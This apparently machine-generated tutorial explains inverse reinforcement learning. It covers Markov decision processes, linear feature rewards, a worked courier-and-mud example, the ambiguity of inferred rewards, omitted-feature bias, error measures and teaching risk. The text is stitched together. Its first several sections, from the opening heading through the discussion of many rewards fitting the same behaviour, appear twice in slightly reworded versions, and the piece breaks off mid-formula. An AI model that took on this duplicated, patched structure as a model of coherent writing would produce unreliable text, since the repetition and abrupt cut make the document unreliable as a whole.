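# How Inverse Reinforcement Learning Depends on Its Features and Its Model of the Expert's Dynamics

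## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what it must be told first

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants, in the form of a reward function, from how the agent behaves. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's foundational *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) proposes using IRL to acquire a skill from an expert's example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

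Researchers call the agent being observed the "expert", although it need not be skilled, and the system that infers the reward the "learner". Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, collect applications that range from teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres, using a pilot's preferences over 24 features, to predicting taxi drivers' routes. Copying the expert's actions works only in the situations in which the expert took them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that following an expert's path down a highway would not work, because the traffic is different each time. A learner that has the reward function can plan new actions when the situation changes.

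Inferring a reward requires more than observed behaviour. Most IRL methods must first be given the features of the world that the reward may depend on and the probability that each action leads to each outcome. An error in either can cause an error in the inferred reward.

### The decision process

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It has five parts:

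- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state s′ from the current state and action;
- a reward function R(s, a), a number for how much the agent wants each state and action;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

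In IRL the learner typically has everything on this list except R. It also has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here t is the time step, and E is the average over the randomness in the policy's choices and the world's responses. Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

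Suppose a courier has to cross a field, and two paths reach the goal. On the short path, the courier slips into mud with probability 0.2, and a slip carries a penalty of 20. The long path is dry but takes two extra steps, each with a penalty of 1. With no discounting (γ = 1), the expected extra penalty is 0.2 × 20 = 4 on the short path and 2 on the long one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses a closely related problem called RiskyPath, simplified from Brian Ziebart's thesis, in which an agent chooses between a long, sure route and a shortcut that goes badly half the time.

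### Rewards made of features

A reward function over thousands of states has thousands of unknown numbers in it, far more than a handful of demonstrations could settle. The standard economy is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, measurable properties of a state or action:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

The designer supplies the features φ, and the learner infers the weights w, which give the reward per unit of each feature. For the courier, the two features count extra steps and slips into mud, and their true weights are −1 and −20.

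Because the reward is linear in the features, the weights come straight out of the average in the formula for value. What remains inside is the vector of feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ],  so that  V(π) = w · μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations earns as much reward as the expert, even without knowing the true weights. Abbeel and Ng prove that if the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, then the two policies' values differ by at most ε.

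| | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extra steps | 0 | 2 |
| Expected slips | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value at w = (−1, −20) | −4 | −2 |
| Share of trips | 12% | 88% |

The last row needs one more assumption, a model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward. A perfect optimiser would take the long path every time. Real experts are less tidy, and a common way to allow for this is Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

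π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / temperature )

A high temperature makes choices nearly random, and a low one makes them nearly optimal. At temperature 1 the courier takes the long path with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.88. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer describe as the most popular formulation, replaces Q with a "soft" version that adds a bonus for randomness in the expert's later choices. The courier makes only one choice, so both rules give the same probability here.

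Applying the exponential to the expected value of an action gives different predictions from applying it to the reward of each possible trip. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) weights whole paths by the exponential of their reward. For worlds with random outcomes, it also multiplies in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour. The paper models its road network without randomness, so it doesn't need the approximation there. On the muddy field, the approximation fails badly. A lucky trip along the short path has no extra penalty and gets weight 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8, an unlucky one gets practically nothing, and the long path gets e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The formula therefore predicts that the courier takes the short path about 86% of the time, when the courier actually takes it 12% of the time.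 Gleave and Toyer attribute this error to the model letting an agent, in effect, choose a good outcome in exchange for a small penalty, whereas a real agent can't control the outcome.

### The loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes most IRL algorithms as an iteration of two coupled steps. Arora and Doshi give a more detailed template, which comes down to this:

1. Guess the weights w.
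2. Solve the decision process with the reward w · φ, which yields the policy that an expert with those weights would follow.
3. Compare this predicted behaviour with the demonstrations, for instance by subtracting one set of feature expectations from the other.
4. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and go back to step 2 until it is small enough.

Methods differ mostly in step 4. Ziebart and colleagues show that the gradient is the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations. Their experiments used a variant that rescales the weights by multiplication, while the plain version adds a small multiple of the difference to each weight. A feature's weight rises if the expert meets the feature more often than predicted and falls if less often. Gleave and Toyer show that, for linear rewards, the same update applied to the causal entropy model climbs towards the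 weights that make the demonstrations most probable. On each pass, Abbeel and Ng's method instead finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then adds the best policy under those weights to the collection. It stops once no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the number of features, not the number of states, which is a large part of the appeal of using features.

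The courier's case is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the learner has data from so many trips that its estimate of the 88% is exact, and that its weights start at zero. The predicted courier then takes each path half the time, averaging 1 extra step and 0.1 slips per trip. The real courier averages 1.76 extra steps and 0.024 slips. So the learner raises the weight on steps by some multiple of 0.76 and lowers the weight on mud by the same multiple of 0.076. Further passes change the weights in the same direction until the predicted courier also takes the long path 88% of the time, when the updates stop.

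### Where the prior knowledge enters

The designer's features limit which rewards the learner can express, because any reward it infers is a weighting of those features. If the courier also liked the view from the long path, no weight would represent that preference, and the loop could only account for its effect on behaviour by adjusting the weights on steps and mud.

The learner uses the transition function at step 2 to predict behaviour from a reward. It must be given the slip probability of 0.2 before it can use a mud weight of −20 to predict which path the courier will take. A learner that assumed a different slip probability would infer a different mud weight from the same 88%.

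Feature expectations depend on both the features, which determine what to count, and the dynamics, which determine how often it occurs. Arora and Doshi make the role of the dynamics explicit with the visitation frequency of a state, the discounted number of times a policy passes through it. The learner computes this frequency by repeatedly pushing the starting distribution forward through T, then multiplies it by the features and sums over states. For the expert's side of the comparison in step 3, the learner can average the features over recorded trips, which already reflect the real dynamics. It has no recordings of the predicted policy, so it has to run that policy through the transition function it was given.

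Two experiments show how much designers specify by hand. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells and gave it 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. They also gave it the exact dynamics, including a 30% chance that a move fails and sends the agent in a random direction. Ziebart and colleagues used over 100,000 miles of driving data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They took the dynamics from a map of more than 300,000 road segments and assumed that every turn leads where the driver intends. Their model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The map approximates a taxi's dynamics well, but there is no such map for a helicopter or a human patient.

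Arora and Doshi list "sensitivity to correctness of prior knowledge" among the primary challenges of IRL, along with the difficulty of accurate inference and the amount of computation required. They say this knowledge enters through the feature functions and the transition function of the MDP that the learner ascribes to the expert. The features must cover everything the expert cares about and distinguish between those things. The transition function must capture any noise precisely, including noise in the expert's actuators. Arora and Doshi suggest either making sure the knowledge is accurate, which they say is often difficult in practice, or making the methods less sensitive to its accuracy, if necessary by learning what the designer would otherwise have supplied.

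### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when both inputs are right, the inferred weights can misrepresent what the expert wants. In the courier example, the loop found weights of about +0.99 per extra step and −0.10 per slip, which would mean that the courier enjoys walking and hardly minds mud.

The calculation is correct. These weights predict the long path 88% of the time, as the true ones do. Under Boltzmann choice, the probabilities depend only on the difference in value between the paths, which is 2 × (step weight) − 0.2 × (mud weight), and the observed 88% fixes that difference at 2. This is one equation with two unknowns, and both the true weights (−1, −20) and the absurd ones satisfy it. If the learner is given the step weight of −1, the behaviour determines a mud weight of exactly −20.

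A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert can infer less. It can conclude only that the long path is at least as good as the short one, which leaves half of all possible weightings consistent with the demonstration. These include the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already treats this degeneracy as a key issue, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to deal with a constant reward that fits all its demonstrations.

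More data of the same kind does not help. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the reward stays ambiguous under all three common models of the expert (optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann) even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. The name for the set of rewards that fit is the "feasible set". For the soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every member of it. In the simplest case, where nothing varies with time, it reads:

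r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ ν(s′) ]

The function ν is free. Pick any number for each state, and the formula returns a reward that produces exactly the observed policy.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave Boltzmann behaviour unchanged, for rewards that may also depend on the next state. The two kinds are potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so no course of action gains an advantage over another. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average fixed. For example, if the courier slips one time in five on the short path, replacing a penalty of 20 for each slip with a penalty of 4 each time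 the courier steps onto the path is a redistribution.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends, according to Skalse and colleagues, on what the reward is for. It does no harm if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same result, so someone who only wants a good policy for the same field, with the same slip probability, can use any reward that these two changes produce. The ambiguity can cause harm when the learner uses the reward somewhere else. Suppose a second field adds a third path, dry and ten steps longer than the short one. The true courier would almost never take it, but a learner with weights of +0.99 and −0.10 would almost always take it. Since the main argument for learning a reward was that it could be used in new situations, I don't think the ambiguity can be dismissed as a technicality.

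## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what it must be told first

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants, expressed as a reward function, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. An early and foundational paper, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), names two uses for IRL: learning a skill from an expert's example, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

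The agent being observed is conventionally called the "expert", although it need not be skilled, and the system that infers the reward is called the "learner". Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, collect applications that range from teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's preferences over 24 features to predicting taxi drivers' routes. Copying the expert's actions works only in the situations where the expert took them, but a learner that has the reward function can plan for new ones. For example, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that blindly following an expert's path down a highway would not work, because the traffic is different each time.

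Besides the expert's behaviour, most IRL methods must be given in advance the features of the world that the reward may depend on and the probability that each action leads to each outcome. An error in either can cause an error in the inferred reward.

### The decision process

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It has five parts:

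- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), or dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state s′ from the current state and action;
- a reward function R(s, a), a number for how much the agent wants each state and action;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the further off they lie.

In IRL, the learner typically has everything on this list except R. It also has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions.

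A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here t is the time step, and E is the average over randomness in the policy's actions and in the environment. Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward.

A courier has to cross a field and can take either of two paths to the goal. On the short path, the courier slips into mud with probability 0.2, and a slip carries a penalty of 20. The long path is dry but takes two extra steps, each with a penalty of 1. With no discounting (γ = 1), the expected extra penalty is 0.2 × 20 = 4 on the short path and 2 on the long one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses a similar problem called RiskyPath, simplified from Brian Ziebart's thesis.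 In RiskyPath, an agent chooses between a long, sure route and a shortcut that goes badly half the time.

### Rewards made of features

A reward function over thousands of states has thousands of unknown numbers in it, far more than a handful of demonstrations could settle. The standard economy is to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, measurable properties of a state or action:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

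The features φ are like the columns of a score sheet, and the weights w are the points per entry. The designer supplies the features, and the learner infers the weights. In the courier example, the two features are extra steps, with a true weight of −1, and slips into mud, with a true weight of −20.

Because the reward is linear in the features, the weights come straight out of the average in the formula for value. What remains inside is the vector of feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects on average:

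μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ],  so that  V(π) = w · μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert even if it doesn't know those weights. Abbeel and Ng show that if the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, then the two policies' values differ by at most ε.

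| | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Expected extra steps | 0 | 2 |
| Expected slips | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value at w = (−1, −20) | −4 | −2 |
| Share of trips | 12% | 88% |

The last row needs one more assumption, a model of how the expert's choices depend on the reward. A perfect optimiser would take the long path every time. Real experts are less tidy, and a common way to allow for this is Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

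π(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / temperature )

As the temperature falls, choices go from nearly random to nearly optimal. At temperature 1, the courier takes the long path with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.88. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer describe as the most popular formulation, changes this rule slightly by replacing Q with a "soft" version that adds a reward for keeping later choices random. The courier makes only one choice, so both rules give the same probability here.

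The exponential applies to the expected value of an action, not to the reward of each possible trip, and this difference affects the predictions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) weighted whole paths by the exponential of their reward. For worlds with random outcomes, they also multiplied by the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour. Their own road network had no randomness, so the approximation caused no error there. On the muddy field it fails badly. A lucky trip along the short path incurs no penalty and gets weight 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8, an unlucky one gets almost nothing, and the long path gets e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The formula predicts that the courier takes the short path about 86% of the time, when the true figure is 12%. Gleave and Toyer attribute the error to the model letting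 an agent, in effect, choose a good outcome for a small penalty, when a real agent can't control the outcome.

### The loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes most IRL algorithms as an iteration of two coupled steps. Arora and Doshi give a more detailed template, which comes down to this:

1. Guess the weights w.
2. Solve the decision process with the reward w · φ, which yields the policy that an expert with those weights would follow.
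3. Compare this predicted behaviour with the demonstrations, for instance by subtracting one set of feature expectations from the other.
4. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and go back to step 2 until it is small enough.

Methods differ mostly in step 4. Ziebart and colleagues show that the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations is the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight. In their experiments they used a variant that rescales the weights by multiplication; the plain version adds a small multiple of the difference to each weight. A feature's weight rises if the expert meets that feature more often than predicted and falls if the expert meets it less often. For linear rewards, Gleave and Toyer show that the same update, applied to the causal entropy model, moves the weights towards those that make the demonstrations most probable.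 Abbeel and Ng instead look on each pass for the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin. They solve for the best policy under those weights, add it to the collection, and stop once the margin falls to ε. The number of demonstrations their method needs grows with the number of features, not the number of states, which is a large part of the appeal of using features.

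The courier's case is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the learner has observed so many trips that its estimate of the 88% is exact, and that its weights start at zero. At first, the predicted courier takes each path half the time, averaging 1 extra step and 0.1 slips per trip. The real courier averages 1.76 extra steps and 0.024 slips, so the learner raises the weight on steps by some multiple of 0.76 and lowers the weight on mud by the same multiple of 0.076. Further updates push in the same direction until the predicted courier also takes the long path 88% of the time, and then they stop.

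### Where the prior knowledge enters

The learner can only infer rewards that are weightings of the designer's features, which are the columns on the score sheet. If the courier also liked the view from the long path, no weight would represent that preference, and the loop would have to account for its effect on behaviour with the weights on steps and mud.

Step 2 uses the transition function to predict behaviour from a reward. We can't predict the courier's path from a mud weight of −20 without also knowing the slip probability, 0.2. A learner that assumed a different slip probability would infer a different mud weight from the same 88%.

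Feature expectations depend on both the features, which determine what to count, and the dynamics, which determine how often it occurs. Arora and Doshi express the role of the dynamics through the visitation frequency of a state, the number of times a policy passes through it, with later visits discounted. The learner computes these frequencies by repeatedly pushing the starting distribution forward through T. Multiplying them by the features and summing over states gives the feature expectations. For the expert's side of the comparison in step 3, the learner can instead average the features over recorded trips, which already reflect the real dynamics. It has no recordings of the predicted policy, so it has to run that policy through the transition function in its model.

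Two experiments show how much designers put in by hand. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They gave it 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and the exact dynamics, including a 30% chance that a move fails and sends the agent in a random direction. Ziebart and colleagues used over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. They took the dynamics from a map of more than 300,000 road segments and assumed that every turn leads where it should. On average, their model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. A road map approximates a taxi's dynamics well, but there is no such map for a helicopter.

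Arora and Doshi list "sensitivity to correctness of prior knowledge" among the primary challenges of IRL, along with the difficulty of accurate inference and the amount of computation required. In their account, prior knowledge enters through the feature functions and the transition function of the MDP that the learner ascribes to the expert. The features have to cover every facet of what the expert cares about and also distinguish the facets from one another. The transitions have to capture any noise precisely, including noise in the expert's actuators. Arora and Doshi say researchers need to ensure that this knowledge is accurate, which they note is often difficult in practice. Researchers also need to make the methods less sensitive to it, or learn from data what the designer would otherwise have supplied.

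### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when both inputs are right, the learned weights can be misleading. In the courier example, the loop stops at weights of about +0.99 per extra step and −0.10 per slip. These weights imply that the courier enjoys walking and hardly minds mud.

The calculation is correct, and these weights predict the long path 88% of the time, as the true ones do. Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of taking each path depends only on the difference in value between the paths, which is 2 × (step weight) − 0.2 × (mud weight). The observed 88% fixes that difference at 2. This gives one equation with two unknowns, and the true weights (−1, −20) lie on the same line of solutions as the absurd ones. If the learner is given the step weight of −1, only the mud weight is unknown, and the behaviour fixes it at exactly −20.

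A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert can infer less. If a courier always took the long path, the learner could conclude only that the long path is at least as good as the short one, which is true under half of all possible weightings. These include the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already treats this degeneracy as a key issue, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to deal with a constant reward that fits all its demonstrations.

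More data of the same kind does not help. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the reward stays ambiguous under optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts alike, even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. The name for the set of rewards that fit is the "feasible set". For the soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every member of it. In the simplest case, where nothing varies with time, it reads:

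r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ ν(s′) ]

The function ν is free. Pick any number for each state, and the formula returns a reward that produces exactly the observed policy.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identify exactly which changes to a reward leave Boltzmann behaviour unchanged, for rewards that may also depend on the next state. There are two kinds. Potential shaping gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves, so no course of action gains an advantage over another. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. For example, if the courier slips one time in five on the short path, a penalty of 4 for stepping onto the path, whether or not it slips, is a redistribution of a penalty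 of 20 for slipping.

Skalse and colleagues argue that whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. It does no harm if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same result, so someone who only wants a good policy for the same field can use the courier's odd weights. It can do harm when the learner uses the reward elsewhere. Suppose another field has a third path that is dry and ten steps longer than the short one. The true courier would almost never take it, but a learner with weights of +0.99 and −0.10 almost always would. The ambiguity therefore weakens the main argument for learning a reward, which is that it can be used in new situations.

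One remedy is to watch the same expert in more than one setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity for soft-optimal experts. For example, on a field where the slip probability is 0.1, both of the courier's paths have a total reward of −2, so the courier takes each half the time. That gives a second equation, 2 × (step weight) − 0.1 × (mud weight) = 0, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are −1 for a step and −20 for mud.

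Without such data, the learner needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes choosing rewards that separate the observed policy as much as possible from the alternatives, while Bayesian methods put a prior distribution over rewards and average. Each of these rules introduces a bias. Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and +1 favours some expert policies over others before the learner sees any demonstrations.

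### Three measures of error

The feasible set contains so many rewards that it is not obvious how to score a learned one. Arora and Doshi discuss several measures, and it is important to distinguish the distance between rewards, the disagreement between policies, and the value gap.

The most direct measure is the distance between rewards, meaning the size of the difference between the learned reward and the true one. For the courier's weights it is about 20, although the two sets of weights predict identical behaviour. Doubling every reward also produces a large distance without changing the optimal policy. Conversely, a reward that is nearly right everywhere except in a few states can produce very different behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) partly fixes these problems with a distance called EPIC, which treats equivalent rewards as identical and bounds how much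 an optimal policy for one reward can lose under the other.

The policy disagreement measure compares what the learner would do with what the expert does. On the original field, the courier's two sets of weights score zero, meaning full agreement. But the measure treats all disagreements alike, and Arora and Doshi object that a mistake in a single state may ruin the task. Agreement is also weak evidence about the reward, as the third path showed.

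The value gap is the true reward lost by following the learner's policy instead of a reference policy:

value gap = V(reference policy) − V(learner's policy), both under the true reward

Arora and Doshi, who call their version inverse learning error, use the expert's policy as the reference, while Lazzati and Metelli use the best policy available in the new environment. The choice matters when the expert is noisy. The courier's average penalty is 2.24 per trip, so a learner that always took the long path would do slightly better than the courier and match the best policy. On the field with the third path, a learner that planned with the odd weights would walk ten extra steps where two would be enough, a gap of 8 against the best policy. Of the three measures, this one is closest to what a user of the system cares about. But it requires the true reward and dynamics, so researchers can compute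 it in simulations, where they wrote both, but not for a human courier.

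## What happens when a feature is missing

Suppose the courier's learner has no feature for mud, only a free weight on extra steps. It still observes the courier taking the long path on 88% of trips, so the long path must still be worth 2 more than the short one (2 is the logarithm of the odds, 0.88 to 0.12). The only difference between the paths that the learner can express is two extra steps, so it solves

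2 × (step weight) = 2

and infers a reward of +1 for every extra step. The true weight is −1. The learner has the sign backwards, and its predictions on this field are still exactly right.

The mud penalty has moved onto the feature that remains, at a rate that depends on how the two features differ between the paths:

inferred step weight = true step weight + true mud weight × (difference in slips ÷ difference in steps) = −1 + (−20) × (−0.2 ÷ 2) = +1

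Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. It can be less destructive than this. For example, a learner with a mud feature but no step feature would infer −10 per slip, which is half the true penalty but has the right sign.

On the original field the mistake does no harm, because a learner that infers a positive reward for walking takes the long path, which is the best one. If the mud dried up, the same learner would still take the long path and lose 2 units of reward on every trip. With no discounting and enough room to walk in circles, it would never reach the goal.

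With both features, trips across a second field can correct a wrong weight. Without the mud feature, a second field just produces a different wrong answer:

| Field where the learner observes the courier | Courier's extra steps per trip | Inferred step weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original field | 1.76 | +1 |
| Slip probability of 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| No mud | 0.24 | −1 |
| Original field plus a dry path ten steps longer than the short one | 1.76 | −0.16 |

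The courier's true weights are the same in every row. In the last row, the courier almost never takes the new path, so the average number of extra steps barely changes. But a courier who enjoyed walking would take the new path most of the time, so the learner must give steps a slightly negative weight. A learner that pools equal numbers of trips from the first two fields settles on a weight of +0.40 and predicts neither field correctly. This poor fit is a hint that something is missing, which trips from the original field alone would not provide.

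Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describe a similar problem. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a small error elsewhere in the model could lower its accuracy below 99%. A learner that selects models only by predictive accuracy would then choose the wrong reward.

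### Missing context that looks like noise

Some missing features vary from case to case, unlike the mud, which made the same path worse on every trip. These features make a consistent expert look erratic. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, conventional IRL may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors are choosing badly. Under Boltzmann choice at temperature 1, the learned reward for every patient would be about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) higher for B than for A. A system that maximised this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who needed A.

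Benac and colleagues tested how much hidden features hurt prediction. In one of their navigation tasks, a hidden variable determines whether the expert turns left or right in a central region. Conventional IRL predicted only 67.9% of the expert's actions in that region, but nearly all of them elsewhere. They also used a simulator of brain tumour treatment, in which the expert decides each month whether to give chemotherapy, and hid progressively more of the patient's state. The share of correctly predicted actions fell from 93.7% to 91.7%, and then to 87.9% when the learner could see only the time step. The decline is small because time alone explains much of the simulated expert's schedule.

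Using real intensive-care records, Benac and colleagues found that conventional IRL matched 54.8% of clinicians' treatments from time alone and 63.2% from all the recorded variables. Adding only the weakly predictive variables to time raised the figure to just 55.2%, so the number of features is a poor guide to whether the important ones are included. The other 37% or so of treatments, which IRL failed to match even with every variable, could reflect information missing from the records, such as a bedside assessment, or inconsistency among clinicians. Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians are near-optimal and estimate how much hidden information that assumption requires. Their percentages measure how often IRL matched treatments, so they don't show how wrong the inferred rewards are.

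A hidden variable causes a further problem if it affects both the expert's action and the outcome. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of a driver following another car. The front car's deceleration affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars. If the learner can't observe the deceleration, it can mistake the effect of the front car's braking for an effect of the driver's action. IRL that uses standard methods to evaluate policies from recorded data may then fail to find a policy that performs as well as the driver.

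### When the missing part is small

No designer's list of features is complete, so it is useful to know how much a minor omission can cost. Write the true reward as a part that the features capture plus a remainder e, and suppose the remainder is never larger than ε in either direction:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + e(s, a),  with |e(s, a)| ≤ ε

The value of a policy splits the same way:

V(π) = w · μ(π) + E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ, aₜ) ]

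The second term can't exceed ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which sums to ε/(1−γ). Now suppose the learner has matched the expert's feature expectations exactly. The first terms are then equal and cancel, and only the remainders can differ. At worst, the expert collects +ε at every step and the learner collects −ε, so

value gap ≤ 2ε / (1−γ)

Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm degrades gracefully when the reward is only approximately linear in the features, for example because a feature is missing, with a loss of at most O(ε). The O notation omits a factor of 2/(1−γ), which is 200 at the discount factor of 0.99 that they used in their grid experiments. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the maximum total is 100. A missing feature worth 0.01 per step can then reduce the total by up to 2, and one worth 0.1 can reduce it by up to 20.

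In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire define the "representation error" of a set of features as the largest remainder left by the best available weights. Their guarantee for a different algorithm includes a term of twice that error divided by 1−γ. The algorithm looks for a policy that beats the expert under the least favourable weights, given that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. That knowledge helps when the features are complete. But a learner that knows steps are bad and has no feature for mud would try to improve on the courier by always taking the short path. The average penalty would rise from 2.24 to 4, so in this case the correct prior knowledge makes the omission more harmful.

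The bound applies to policies that match the expert's feature expectations. It doesn't guarantee that the learned weights are nearly right, and it is of little use when the omission is large, as it is with the mud.

One way to avoid missing a feature is to supply enough features to represent any reward, which Abbeel and Ng note is possible with a separate feature for each state and action. However, the number of demonstrations in their guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features. On their grid, replacing the 64 block features with one for each of the 16,384 cells would multiply the number of demonstrations by more than 400 at 95% confidence.

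### Teaching risk

The bound above treats the remainder as an arbitrary error. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give it more structure. They assume that the true reward is exactly linear in k features, with a weight vector w* of length 1, but that the learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). They call the matrix A the learner's "worldview". In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest. It can also blend features, as a sensor does when it responds to two things at once.

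Some changes to the feature vector make no difference to what the learner sees. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, which together form the kernel of A. For the courier's learner without a mud feature, the kernel is the mud axis, since any number of slips looks the same as none. Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk as the largest amount of true reward that can lie along a hidden direction of length 1:

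ρ(A; w*) = max { w* · v : Av = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }

The risk is the length of the orthogonal projection of w* onto the kernel of A. It ranges from 0, when nothing the learner misses affects the reward, to 1, when everything that affects the reward is hidden. If A only drops features, the risk is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. The courier's weights, rescaled to length 1, are about −0.05 for steps and −0.999 for mud, so hiding the mud gives a risk of 0.999 and hiding the steps gives 0.05. Both numbers depend on the units used to measure the features.

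Suppose the learner matches the expert's feature expectations perfectly in its own view. Any difference that remains between the two policies must lie in the kernel, so the difference in true reward is at most ρ times the distance between their feature expectations. Theorem 1 extends this to a learner that matches only approximately. If the mismatch in the learner's view is smaller than δ, then

|V(expert) − V(learner)| < δ / σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) × D

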